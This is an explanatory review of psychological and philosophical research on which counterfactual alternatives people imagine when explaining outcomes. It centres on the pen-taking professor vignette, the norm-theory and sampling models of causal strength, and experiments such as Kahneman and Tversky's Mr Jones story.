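# Norm-conforming counterfactuals in explanation: why people restore what should have happened

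## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Counterfactual thinking is imagining how things could have gone but did not. People do it a lot after something goes wrong. Since the early 1980s, psychologists, later joined by experimental philosophers, have studied which of the many possible changes to the past people imagine. One answer is that people look for a broken rule and imagine that somebody had kept it. They explain the outcome by comparing what happened with that imagined world, and they neglect other changes that would have prevented the outcome just as well.

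The standard example is a story about pens that Knobe and Fraser (2008) presented to participants in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) built a theory of causal judgement around it in *Cause and Norm*. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take pens too, even though the receptionist keeps e-mailing them about the rule. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant meet at the desk and each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but she has no pens left.

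Several things could have saved her:

- Professor Smith takes no pen, as the rule requires.
- The assistant takes no pen, though the rule lets her have one.
- The department bought a bigger box of pens the month before.
- The receptionist, finding her desk empty, borrows a pen from a visitor.
- The receptionist, finding her desk empty, steals a pen from a colleague's bag.

Hitchcock and Knobe discuss only two of these counterfactuals, the ones in which Smith takes no pen and in which the assistant takes none. The other three are easy to add, as are many more.

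Each line of the list describes a counterfactual alternative (an alternative, for short), which is a way things could have gone but did not. The five are equal as far as cause and effect go, because any one of them would have left the receptionist with a pen. The pens ran out because the professor and the assistant each took one, so a pen would have been left if either had refrained. An outcome that needs all its causes together has a conjunctive structure. When any one cause is enough by itself, as when two people each drop a lit match in the same dry grass, the structure is disjunctive, and undoing only one cause does not prevent the outcome.

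The alternatives differ in how early they come in the causal sequence. The bigger box is a remote alternative, meaning that it changes something several causal steps before the outcome. The order fills the cupboard, and the cupboard supplies the desk, before anybody takes anything. Borrowing and stealing are downstream alternatives, which leave Smith's pen in Smith's pocket and change something that happened afterwards. Stealing also breaks a rule, so if people never mention it, we can't tell from their silence alone whether they are ignoring it because it comes late or because it is wrong.

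A norm is a standard that an event can meet or breach. Prescriptive norms concern what ought to happen, statistical norms what usually happens, and functional norms how a thing should work. Hitchcock and Knobe count functional norms as prescriptive, along with moral norms, laws and institutional policies. The pen rule is a policy. If it is wrong for a professor to take a pen from a desk, that is only because the department has a reasonable rule against it.

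The story is useful in large part because it separates prescriptive norms from statistical ones. Smith and the assistant each did what people in their positions usually do. *The good, the bad, and the timely* points out that the two acts are equally typical and raise the chance of the shortage by the same amount. Only Smith's act breaks a rule, so if people treat the two acts differently, frequency cannot be the reason.

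### Two senses of "norm-conforming"

The claim that people prefer norm-conforming alternatives needs clarifying, because "norm-conforming alternative" has a loose sense and a strict one. The pen story shows the difference between them.

In the loose sense, an alternative is norm-conforming if nobody in it does anything new that breaks a rule. Four of the five alternatives meet this definition, including the bigger box, the borrowed pen, and the one in which the assistant takes no pen, since the rule allows her a pen but does not oblige her to take it. Only the theft fails. A preference for norm-conforming alternatives in this sense would explain why people don't dwell on the fact that the receptionist could have stolen from a colleague, but not why they dwell on Smith.

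In the strict sense, the alternative must replace an actual breach with conduct (or, for a machine, functioning) that meets the norm. Only the alternative in which Smith takes no pen does that. This is a norm-restoring alternative, the kind the claim requires. The same breach can have several such alternatives. Smith could have kept the rule by going without a pen or by buying his own on the way in.

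The assistant is the hard case because the pen experiments compare her with Professor Smith. Hitchcock and Knobe describe her not taking a pen as a way of letting the professor go on breaking the rule and then cancelling out the effect. In their general account they go further and say that interventions like this one leave every abnormality in place and add new ones. Her restraint counts as abnormal in the sense that assistants there typically do take pens, so not taking one would be unusual as well as inconvenient. The same alternative can therefore satisfy the prescriptive norm, depart from the statistical norm, and do nothing to undo the professor's violation. Anyone who calls it norm-conforming, or denies that it is, has to say which norm they mean.

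In its strict sense, the claim does not cover bad outcomes in which everyone did what was permitted and usual and every machine worked, because there is no breach to repair. People still think "if only" in such cases, so something else must guide them.

### Where the claim comes from

The general claim comes from *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), an experimental study of how people interpret why-questions. Towards the end, Besch and Gerstenberg summarise an earlier article, *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019), by saying that explanatory reasoning "privileges norm-conforming counterfactual alternatives" over others that are equally possible but norm-violating, causally remote or downstream. They add that explanations are "structured around restoring what should have happened", and not around just any change that would have led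 to a different result.

The alternative in which the assistant takes no pen is not one of the three kinds that people supposedly neglect, yet it is the one that the pen experiments compared with Smith's obedience. It doesn't violate a norm, as the theft does, because she breaks no rule by leaving the pens alone. Her act comes at the same step in the story as Smith's, so the alternative is neither remote, like the bigger box, nor downstream, like the borrowed pen. The other half of the summary, the claim that people restore what should have happened, excludes it, because nobody can say that the assistant should have left the pens alone.

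The looseness seems to have come from the summary. In *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, a conference paper that preceded the 2019 article, Phillips and Kominsky (2017) favour the theory that a breach makes people see more relevance in alternatives where "the norm violations are replaced by norm-conforming events". Here "norm-conforming" describes the event that replaces the breach, so the definition already includes the repair. In Besch and Gerstenberg's sentence, the same adjective describes the alternative as a whole, and a reader can take it loosely. This small shift changes which experiments count as support.

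In this work, "relevance" means how far people think an alternative is worth considering, as distinct from whether they can imagine it. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, illustrate the difference with a group of people who give a terrible presentation. It seems relevant that they could have prepared longer. The presentation also would not have gone badly if the earth's gravity had suddenly vanished. People can reason about that if told to, but they will still think it pointless. Neglecting an alternative can therefore mean never thinking of it, or thinking of it and dismissing it. The claim does not distinguish between these, and different experimental tasks measure one or the other.

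Kominsky and Phillips ran four experiments, all of which asked participants about causes and some of which also asked about relevance. They tested whether the two kinds of judgement move together, whether the causal structure of a story alters the link between them, whether drawing attention to an alternative directly changes who or what people call the cause, and whether a malfunctioning tool attracts blame-like causal judgements as a misbehaving person does. Similarly, participants in the 2017 paper read about gardeners and fertiliser, or about a faulty vending machine, and said what had caused the trouble and whether it was relevant to consider what someone could have done differently. They were not asked to explain the outcome or a moral judgement about it. As Kominsky and Phillips describe them, none of their four experiments compared a norm violation with a remote cause or a later event.

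"Explanatory reasoning" is Besch and Gerstenberg's extension of a result about causal judgement. It is a natural extension, and the two are linked by causal selection, which means singling out one of several contributing factors as "the cause". A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people say that the spark caused it. Many philosophers have regarded this habit as a nuisance. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have no right to give the name to one of them. David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation dominated the later debate, declined to say anything about how people choose. Psychologists have found the choice more interesting. According to *Plural Causes*, it depends mainly on what people know about the rule connecting causes to outcome and on how normal they take each event to be.

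On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, when something abnormal happens, such as Professor Smith taking a pen, people regard as relevant the alternative in which something more normal happens instead. They notice that the receptionist would then have had her pen, so they judge that Smith's act caused the problem. She would also have had a pen if the assistant had not taken one, but people may never consider that alternative, so they are less inclined to call the assistant a cause. As this account predicts, Knobe and Fraser's participants agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did.

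To extend this to explanation, we must also assume that people asked why something happened would cite what they had singled out as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe address this step only with a thought experiment. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times a page. They write that if we were asked to explain the rejection, we would say that the paper had gone to a reviewer with bizarre views, not that it had too many "and"s, although a version with hardly any would have got through. Their prediction is surely right, but it concerns a single example, chosen because it is so clear. Causal ratings on a seven-point scale are also a poor substitute for the explanations people would volunteer.

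Another gap is that someone who agrees that Smith caused the problem has not said what they imagine happening instead. According to the theory, they imagine Smith keeping the rule. They may have had that in mind, or they may just have been annoyed with him.

### Alternatives and foils

Besch and Gerstenberg draw on a long line of philosophers and psychologists who hold that explanations are contrastive. A full answer to a why-question has the form "E happened and not E′, because of C and not C′", where E is the event we want to explain and E′ is its foil, the alternative the person asking had in mind. Speakers hardly ever mention the foil, so the listener has to infer it.

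Their example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and famously replied that that was where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of not robbing them, but Sutton answered as if asked why he robbed banks instead of other places. The wording of the question fits both foils, and an answer for one doesn't help with the other.

The difference between C′ and E′ matters here. In the pen story, E is the receptionist's having no pen, and E′ is her having one. C is Smith's taking a pen, and C′ is his leaving it where it was. All five alternatives lead to the same E′, since in each of them she can write down her message. They differ only in how she comes to have a pen. The claim about norm-restoring alternatives is primarily about C′, the change in the causes that people have in mind, so an experiment on how people identify E′ does not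 directly test it.

The two sides affect each other. Suppose the receptionist has never run out before, and a colleague asks why there are no pens *today*. The foil is now an ordinary day. But professors take pens on ordinary days too, which is why she keeps sending the e-mails. Smith's breach therefore no longer distinguishes today from the foil, and a good answer would have to mention something else, perhaps that the last delivery was short. The remote alternative, which seemed irrelevant when it was listed, becomes the one that matters. People's interest in the broken rule may depend a good deal on which question they think they are answering.

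The norm-restoring alternative can also be the foil itself, when the question is about the breach. "Why did Professor Smith take a pen?" would usually mean "and not leave it alone, as he ought to have done", so the thing that should have happened stands in the place of E′. Sutton's questioner was asking this kind of question and intended a law-abiding life as the foil, but Sutton answered as if the foil were robbing somewhere other than a bank. Besch and Gerstenberg offer the claim about norms as a possible starting point for further research on how people infer foils. Their own experiment compared other predictors, such as what people thought could have happened instead, and did not vary whether anyone had broken a rule.

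## Theories of which alternatives come to mind

The claim that people restore what should have happened needs a mechanism. Any of the five alternatives would have left the receptionist with a pen, so if people think of Smith obeying the rule before they think of a bigger box or the assistant holding back, cause and effect alone can't explain why. Early theories describe which alternatives come to mind easily. Later ones are formulas that use those alternatives to calculate how much something caused the outcome.

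### Norm theory

In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued that people often judge how surprising an event is by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, rather than with an expectation they already held. People remember some of these alternatives and construct others on the spot. In one example, a diner tastes the soup in a restaurant and winces. If a second guest then tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry, an onlooker isn't surprised. The onlooker need not have predicted the cry, because it brings the wince to mind and seems normal by comparison.

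A "norm" in this theory is the set of alternatives that an event evokes, not a rule or an average. An event is abnormal when very different alternatives come easily to mind, so abnormal events evoke alternatives by definition. The theory's substantive claims are its hypotheses about mutability, which is how readily people change a given feature of an event when they imagine the event happening differently.

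When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they change exceptions into routines far more readily than the reverse. The best-known evidence comes from a story about a man who dies in a car accident after leaving work early or taking an unusual route home. Most people wished he had kept to his routine. Kahneman and Miller asked 138 people about two men who each gave a hitchhiker a lift and lost their money to him. One almost never picked up hitchhikers and the other often did. Most (88%) expected the man who had made an exception to feel more regret, but 77% thought other people would criticise the man with the risky habit more. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* describes two preregistered studies with 684 participants that reproduced the hitchhiker result and a similar one about car accidents.

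People also prefer to imagine improvements. In an unpublished study by Daniel Read, participants saw the hands of two card players and had to change one card so that the outcome would have been different. Strong hands are rarer than weak ones, so a preference for routine would lead people to weaken the winning hand. Most strengthened the losing hand instead. This is the closest norm theory comes to the claim that people restore what should have happened, but the resemblance is weak because a player with a poor hand has done nothing wrong.

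Other hypotheses in the theory count against the claim that people restore what should have happened. When Read asked people to complete "A would have won if ...", they nearly always changed A's cards, although changing B's would have worked as well. Kahneman and Miller concluded that people alter whatever they are attending to and leave the rest as background. They suggested that this is partly why people blame the victims of crimes. A report that dwells on the victim makes the attacker's act a fixed part of the scene, so the audience wonders why the victim walked home that way. Only the attacker broke a rule in such a story, yet on this account the attack is the last thing people think of undoing. If this speculation is right, attention can override a broken rule.

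Kahneman and Miller also held that the later of two events is easier to change than the earlier one. They based this on a small demonstration in which people asked to replace one letter of the pair XF mostly replaced the F. If that generalises, the borrowed pen should come to mind sooner than Smith's obedience. Norm theory therefore lists factors that affect which alternatives people imagine, but it doesn't weight them, so it can't predict which alternative will come to mind when the factors conflict.

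### Relevance and ranked worlds

Hitchcock and Knobe adopted the idea that abnormal events bring more normal alternatives to mind, and in *Cause and Norm* they put all kinds of norm on one scale. They proposed that people give each possibility a single overall degree of normality that combines frequency and rightness. They suspect that people came to combine the two because each is a rough guide to the other. Assuming that people will do what is best helps predict what they will do, and noticing that many people choose an option helps in judging whether it is bad.

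Relevance, on this account, works almost like a gate, and the alternatives to a normal event may never get through it.

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) rank possible worlds by normality, though they allow that some pairs have no ranking. A world fixes every variable in the story: whether Smith takes a pen, whether the assistant does, and whether the receptionist is left without one. To show that Smith's act was a cause, you have to find a world in which he takes no pen and the problem does not arise. This world is called the witness, and it must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Causation comes in degrees because a more normal witness makes the act a better cause.

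Because the ranking covers whole worlds, it can handle the case of the assistant. A world in which she leaves the pens alone still contains Smith's breach, and she is behaving unusually in it. The world in which Smith abstains contains neither, so it ranks higher. Smith's breach also remains in the worlds with the bigger box and the borrowed pen, so they at best tie with the actual world, and the world with the theft ranks below it. The strict, norm-restoring sense of the claim therefore follows from the ranking without a separate rule about repair.

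Ranking alternatives is less useful for explaining differences between stories. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, note that Halpern and Hitchcock's account is meant to explain why people rate two events in one story differently, not why they rate the same event differently when the story changes. Most experiments compare ratings of the same event across stories.

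### The sampling model

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a quantitative model in which people judge whether C caused E by imagining the situation many times. Each time, C happens or doesn't at random, with a probability, P(C), that depends on how normal C is. This single number combines how often C happens with how well it conforms to rules.

In a round without C, the person keeps everything else as it was and checks whether E goes away. This is a check on whether C was necessary. In a round with C, the person lets the other causes vary according to their own normality and checks whether E happens anyway, which is a check on whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is the share of rounds that pass their check. Over many rounds it settles at:

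strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

In a conjunctive structure, the outcome E needs both C and the other cause, A. Removing C always removes E, so necessity is 1. C is sufficient only when A is also present, so sufficiency is P(A), and the formula becomes 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). In a disjunctive structure, either cause is enough. Removing C changes nothing because A is still present, so necessity is 0. C is always sufficient, so sufficiency is 1 and the formula reduces to P(C).

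Suppose Professor Smith's taking a pen has a normality of 0.1 and the assistant's taking one has a normality of 0.9. Each person's strength is the share of passes in 100 imagined rounds. A round passes if the receptionist has a pen when that person takes none, or has no pen when that person takes one. In the rounds about Smith, he takes no pen in 90, and all 90 pass. He takes one in the other 10, and nine of those pass because the assistant takes one too. His strength is therefore 0.99. In the rounds about the assistant, she takes no pen in 10, and all 10 pass. She takes one in the other 90, but only nine of those pass because Smith takes one in only nine of them. Her strength is therefore 0.19.

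For the disjunctive case, Icard and colleagues used a motion detector that goes off if anybody is in a room. Suzy should be there (0.9) and Billy should not (0.1), but both walk in.

| Structure | Cause | Normality | Passes when absent | Passes when present | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Smith | 0.1 | 90 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.99 |
| Both needed | Assistant | 0.9 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.19 |
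| Either enough | Billy | 0.1 | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Either enough | Suzy | 0.9 | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0.90 |

People mostly imagine away abnormal causes, and imagining a cause away counts in its favour only if the outcome disappears with it. When the outcome needs both causes, it would not happen without the abnormal one, so people favour the abnormal cause. When either cause is enough, the outcome would still happen without the abnormal one, so the preference reverses.

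The table also shows that the pen result depends heavily on one alternative, in which Smith obeys the rule. That alternative supplies 90 of his 99 passes. It also lowers the score of the assistant, who broke no rule, because the assistant's act empties the desk only in rounds where Smith breaks the rule.

The formula does not quite fit the assistant's case. Because P(C) is a probability, the more normal it is for her to take a pen, the less normal it must be for her to refrain. In norm theory, two incompatible things can both be perfectly normal, which seems a better description of someone who is free to take a pen or not. The figure of 0.9 has to come from the fact that assistants usually do take pens.

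### How well the tests bear it out

Icard and colleagues built the model to fit three patterns that experiments had already found in causal ratings. People rate a cause higher when it is abnormal (abnormal inflation) and lower when the other cause is abnormal (supersession). Supersession disappears when either cause alone is enough to produce the outcome.

In one of the earlier experiments, Alex wins a board game only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. People gave the coin less credit for the win when the number was 11 than when it was 2, though the coin was equally fair in both cases. When either heads or a high enough roll was sufficient to win, the number made no difference to the coin's credit. Icard and colleagues found no older measure of causal strength, such as how far a cause raises the probability of its effect, that matched more than two of the three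 patterns.

The first experiment tested the new prediction, the reversal, with 480 people recruited online, and the analysis included the 426 who understood their story. The stories involved the motion detector, a bridge collapse, deleted data and a car that needed starting. Suzy always followed the rules, and Billy sometimes broke one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. A second experiment, with 370 people in the analysis, replaced broken rules with unusual events.

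| Average rating | Both needed: abnormal | Both needed: normal | Either enough: abnormal | Either enough: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rule | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unusual event | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The drop in the disjunctive columns is hard to explain if people call Billy the cause because they blame him, since he has done the same wrong however the detector is wired. Nor is the drop evidence that people stop thinking about the broken rule. On the model, they picture Billy staying out of the room just as often as before, but this doesn't count toward calling him the cause, because Suzy would have set off the detector anyway.

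Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of witnesses doesn't seem to work well here. Preventing the alarm requires removing both Billy and Suzy from the room, so the same world is the witness for each of them, and the ranking can't place one above the other.

The sampling model predicts the directions of the effects better than their sizes. If a breach lowers P(C) by some amount, the formula lowers C's strength by the same amount when either cause is enough, and raises it by 1 − P(A) times that amount when both are needed. The drop should therefore be at least as large as the rise. For broken rules, the drop was 0.93 points and the rise was 2.24. For unusual events, the two were closer, at 0.78 and 1.00.

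Agreement on a seven-point scale need not rise linearly with causal strength, and Icard and colleagues tried to predict the directions of effects, not their sizes. Still, this is the pattern to expect if blame raises the ratings of rule-breakers beyond what the counterfactuals contribute. Icard and colleagues allow for that possibility. Billy's breach raised his rating least in the one story with a good outcome, and they suggest that people may not like to credit a wrongdoer with a success.

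Gill and colleagues test the formula further by letting both people misbehave. Suppose Sam's and Brook's acts are both needed for an outcome, and a breach has a probability of 0.1 and good conduct 0.9. If Brook behaves, a breach by Sam raises Sam's causal strength from 0.91 to 0.99. If Brook also breaks a rule, Sam's breach raises it from 0.19 to 0.91. Brook's breach lowers Sam's strength much less when Sam also commits one, because Brook's conduct matters only in the rounds where Sam acts, and Sam rarely acts when the act is a breach.

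In the first experiment, 1,000 people read stories such as one about a library with two copies of a new book. Sam and Brook each either borrow a copy properly or, owing too much in late fees to borrow, slip it into a bag. Breaking the rules raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points when Brook followed them and by 2.75 when Brook broke them too. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it was fairly weak (p = 0.019). The evidence was much stronger in the second experiment, where 3,000 people read about faulty wires or an alien's organs and the corresponding increases were 0.98 and 1.55.

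These results rule out the simple idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation, so that whatever Sam gains, Brook must lose. The observed difference is much smaller than the ninefold difference that 0.1 and 0.9 would predict. Less extreme numbers would predict a smaller difference, but nobody had fixed the numbers in advance.

The rival accounts do not clearly predict the interaction. Gill and colleagues assigned numerical degrees of normality to Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking and found that the ranking could fit the data if those degrees satisfied a certain inequality. The inequality can be rearranged into the claim that Sam's breach matters more when Brook misbehaves too, which is the interaction the ranking was meant to explain.

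The sampling model treats frequency and rules alike, which implies that two improbable events should interact in the same way as two rule violations. Gill and colleagues found no such interaction in existing data from a study in which participants saw urns of coloured balls and judged what had caused a win. Perhaps the interaction occurs only with rules, or perhaps people who see explicit odds calculate the answer instead of relying on intuition.

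None of this shows that people draw samples. Icard and colleagues say that they did not test that, and that the formula would still hold if P(C) were only a measure of normality. The formula also covers only two independent causes acting directly on an outcome. Suppose Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* reports that most people think Mike caused it more than Peter did. To handle such cases, the model needs further assumptions about which facts people hold fixed.

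### A rival that stays close to what happened

Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, keep the idea of sampling but change what people sample and how they score it. In their example, a player draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. The first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue and six black. Alice draws green and blue. If people imagined other rounds strictly according to their probability, they would mostly imagine her drawing two black balls, which is a strange picture of how *this* round might have gone.

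Quillien and Lucas assume that the odds of imagining each draw shift towards what actually happened, following an earlier model of how people reason about "if" statements. If the odds shift halfway, the chance of imagining green rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the chance of imagining blue rises from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, people then judge how strongly each draw correlates with winning across all the imagined rounds. The correlation is about 0.72 for green and 0.52 for blue, so green, the rarer ball, gets more credit. Without the shift, the correlations would be 0.61 and 0.25, so staying close to reality narrows the gap between the two causes.

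This model also predicts the reversal. If the two causes have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the less likely (abnormal) cause scores about 0.94 and the other about 0.10 when both are needed, and the scores swap when either is enough. The model differs from that of Icard and colleagues on how the probability of one cause affects judgments of the other in disjunctive cases. If the dice would almost certainly have won the game anyway, the coin hardly correlates with winning, so the coin should get more credit as the dice become less likely to succeed. Icard's formula predicts no change, and the board-game experiment showed none.

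Quillien and Lucas found that past data were broadly consistent with their model but did little to distinguish it from competing models. They then ran four new experiments and report that their model fitted people's judgements better than those models did.

The model is incomplete for broken rules. Smith usually does take pens, so probability alone would not lead people to imagine him refraining, and the model's bias towards what actually happened makes this even less likely. The rule has to be added as a separate factor that changes the probabilities, as it is in Icard and colleagues' account.

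In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues compared several ways people might generate the alternatives. They taught 47 students that, in mice, hormone A usually produces hormone B, and that either B or hormone C usually produces hormone D. Each student then made 56 judgements. Some were ordinary predictions, some were about what a particular mouse would have been like if a hormone had been absent or present, and some were about how much D's presence was due to A, B or C.

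Quillien and Lucas's model, in which imagined alternatives are pulled towards the actual world, had an average correlation of 0.68 with individual students' answers. A new model did equally well. In this model, people start from the actual world, make small random changes to its hidden background conditions, and stop before they get very far. A similar model in which people change the hormones themselves reached 0.61, and a baseline that ignored what had actually happened reached 0.57. The baseline still best described about a fifth of the students, who answered "what if it had been otherwise?" much as they answered a plain prediction question. The two leading models matched the group's average ratings closely (about 0.95) and individual students' causal ratings less well (0.73).

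All four models used the same correlation measure to turn alternatives into causal ratings, so the study did not compare Quillien's approach with Icard's. It also included no abnormal hormones. It does support the claim that the alternatives most people imagine stay close to what actually happened.

Quillien and Lucas's model also applies to remote causes, which the two-cause formulas leave out. Rehder and colleagues give the example of a cook whose bacon sets off a smoke detector, which annoys the neighbours. If each link can fail, the model assigns the detector a causal strength of 0.59 and the bacon 0.33. The bacon gets less credit because there are more steps at which chance can intervene, and norms play no part. But when students judged a mouse with all four hormones, they gave the remote hormone, A, more credit than the leading models predicted.

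### Why a mind would work this way

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people imagine breaches of norms undone because breaches are what it makes sense to correct. In a factory where Lauren should oil the machines and Jane should not, Lauren forgets and a machine breaks down. Having Jane oil it would also have saved it, but the production line is set up for her to be elsewhere, so moving her may cause trouble that nobody foresaw. Having Lauren do her job returns the factory to a state that somebody has already designed to work. With moral rules, the reason is simply that it is better to stop someone doing wrong than to inconvenience someone who isn't. With events that are merely unusual, the reason is that correcting the unusual factor leaves in place the ordinary conditions we will meet again.

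The argument also covers good outcomes. Suppose a doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist signs as usual, and the patient recovers. If the hospital wants more such recoveries, it should try to change what doctors do, since the pharmacists already sign. The breach is again the place to intervene, but nobody would wish that the doctor had obeyed the policy. Noticing the breach is useful here, though "restoring what should have happened" would be the wrong description of it.

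Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the habit is useful, but they explicitly decline to claim that people have it because it is useful. They support its usefulness with examples like these, but in other cases the habit looks less helpful. A department that wants a pen on the desk every Monday might do better to order a bigger box than to send the professors another e-mail. Hitchcock and Knobe set economic cost aside, but the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the person who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it most cheaply, and on that view there would be a strong case for the bigger box.

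A different proposal is that people look for causes that would have the same effect in other circumstances. The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) contrasts this with Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal, arguing that a search for such causes gives no reason to expect normality to matter much. Quillien and Lucas think it does give a reason. On their view, oxygen is a poor cause of a forest fire because there is usually oxygen without a fire.

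The sampling formula helps here because its sufficiency term roughly measures this kind of portability. Smith's act empties the desk whenever the assistant takes her usual pen, while hers empties it only when a professor breaks the rule, so portability alone would favour Smith. But the term depends on the normality of the *other* cause, not the cause's own, so it can't explain why Billy's rating rose from 3.37 to 5.61 when only Billy's conduct changed. Explaining that rise requires that people also imagine him behaving properly.

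Another suggestion is that people think of good options first because doing so is useful. Somebody looking for a way to avoid a bad outcome wants one that doesn't create a new problem, and possibilities in which people keep the rules are usually the ones we are trying to bring about. Read's card players showed this tendency when they improved the losing hand, and speeded judgements test more directly whether good options come to mind first. Neither kind of experiment shows that the tendency is useful, which would require comparing people who search this way with people who don't.

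Finally, attention is limited. Nobody can work through every way the pens might have lasted until the afternoon, and Kahneman and Miller guessed that a single event can bring perhaps half a dozen alternatives to mind at once. Limited attention explains why people consider only a few alternatives, but not why Smith's obedience is among them, so a full explanation also needs one of the other reasons.

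Rehder and colleagues built models that limit how many steps people take away from the actual world. The best of these fitted the data as well as a model with no such limit, so the fit can't show that the limit is real. Unlike the unlimited model, the limited one makes predictions about response times and about how people respond under time pressure, but the researchers had not yet tested them.

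## Experiments that ask people how things could have gone differently

The most direct way to test these theories about what people imagine is to ask people to imagine something. Researchers tell participants a short story, usually one that ends badly, and ask them to finish a sentence beginning "If only..." or to say what could have happened differently. Most researchers count only the first answer, assuming it came to mind most easily. Participants don't choose from a list, so if someone answers that Professor Smith could have left the pens alone, they thought of Smith following the rule themselves.

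The question in these experiments usually specifies the alternative outcome, or foil, and asks participants to supply the change in the causes, so it tests which changes people prefer, not how they infer the foil. It also prompts people to imagine an alternative when they might not have done so on their own. Byrne (2016) reports in the review *Counterfactual Thought* that people reflecting on a past event spontaneously give about twice as many causal explanations as thoughts about how it could have gone otherwise.

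### Mr Jones and the drugged driver

The best-known of these experiments appeared in a technical report by Kahneman and Tversky (1981), *The Simulation Heuristic*, which became a book chapter the following year. It uses a story about Mr Jones, a banker with three children, who leaves his office at the regular time. The day is exceptionally clear, so he drives home along the shore instead of by his usual route. At a major intersection the light turns amber, and he brakes hard, as he often does, although he could easily have gone through. When the light changes he starts across, and a teenage boy under the influence of drugs drives a truck into the intersection at top speed and kills him.

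Other students read a version in which Mr Jones takes his regular route but leaves work early to do some chores for his wife. Everyone then continued the family's thought, "If only...". The table gives the number of first answers of each kind.

| What the answer changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |
| What he did at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
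| The drugged driver | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

(The columns add up to 65 and 62 answers, slightly more than the 62 and 61 students reported for the two groups.)

Students changed the route or the time far more often when it was unusual. Kahneman and Tversky called a change that removes something surprising a "downhill" change, after cross-country skiing, where going down from a peak to a valley is quicker than climbing back. Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, but no student wrote this.

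The norm people restored in this experiment was a habit, since neither driving along the shore nor leaving early to help a sick wife breaks a rule. The boy in the truck was the only person who did something plainly wrong, yet just 31 of the 127 answers (24%) removed him. The usual summary, that most people put Mr Jones back into his routine, barely fits the route version (51%) and doesn't fit the time version. There, 26% of the answers undid the early departure, and the amber light and the driver each drew more answers.

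The answers about the amber light are odd on any theory of norms. Mr Jones stopped at the light, so the change that saves him is presumably that he drives through it. That would be out of character for him, and drivers are supposed to stop at an amber light. Yet 33 answers changed this part of the story, slightly more than the number that removed the other driver.

Kahneman and Tversky explained the neglect of the driver by attention, as norm theory later would. The students had to think as Mr Jones's family would, so they changed something about Mr Jones. To test this "focus rule", Kahneman and Tversky gave the driver a name, Tom Searler, and a history. Tom's father had found him at home on drugs, they quarrelled, and Tom grabbed the keys and drove off. Of the students who completed the sentence for Tom's relatives, 68% removed Tom from the scene, compared with 28% of those who completed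 it for Mr Jones's relatives.

Tom did the same wrong in both cases, so the difference must come from whose side the students took. Even the students on Tom's side most often imagined that the keys had not been on the table, rather than that Tom had been sober or obedient, although there is hardly anything wrong with leaving keys on a table.

Byrne describes a related result in which a drunk driver swerves across the road and hits Mr Jones, who has taken an unusual route. People asked for the cause name the drunk driver, but people asked for an "if only" put Mr Jones back on his usual road. On Byrne's account, causal explanations pick out a strong cause that goes together with the outcome, while "if only" thoughts look for a condition whose removal would have prevented it. If so, people can cite a breach when they explain an outcome but change something else when they imagine an alternative.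 The pen story can't show this difference, because people focus on Smith in both tasks.

### A return to habit or a better result

Mr Jones would have survived on his usual route, so his story can't show whether people imagine him taking it because it is his routine or because it leads to a better outcome. Dixon and Byrne, in *‘If only’ counterfactuals about exceptional actions*, tried to separate the two with a card game. Peter usually bets €10. This time he considers €20, which is also unusual for him, and settles on €30. Three players will probably match a €10 bet, two will match €20 and only one will match €30.

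In the first experiment Peter loses. Of the 30 students who simply read the story and completed "Things could have been different if...", half imagined him making his usual small bet, and 20% imagined the medium one. In the second experiment he wins, and the preference reversed, with 53% of 36 students choosing the medium bet and 19% the usual one. Dixon and Byrne conclude that people restore the usual act only when no other unusual act might have turned out better.

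An even simpler explanation is possible, in which Peter's habits play no part. In both experiments, the favourite alternative was the one with the best possible result. When Peter lost €30, he would have lost €20 with the medium bet and €10 with the small one. When he won €30, a small bet matched by three players could have brought him at most the same €30, and a medium bet €40. Dixon and Byrne reject this explanation for the first experiment because few people judged the small bet to be the best one. But people made that judgement before they knew that Peter would lose, and they may have thought better of the small bet afterwards.

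The standard effect also weakened after a single question about strategy. Another 30 students had to explain, before learning the result, what Peter's best decision would be. Only 20% of them then wished for the routine small bet, and 63% wished for things other than the bets, such as better cards, better luck or not playing at all.

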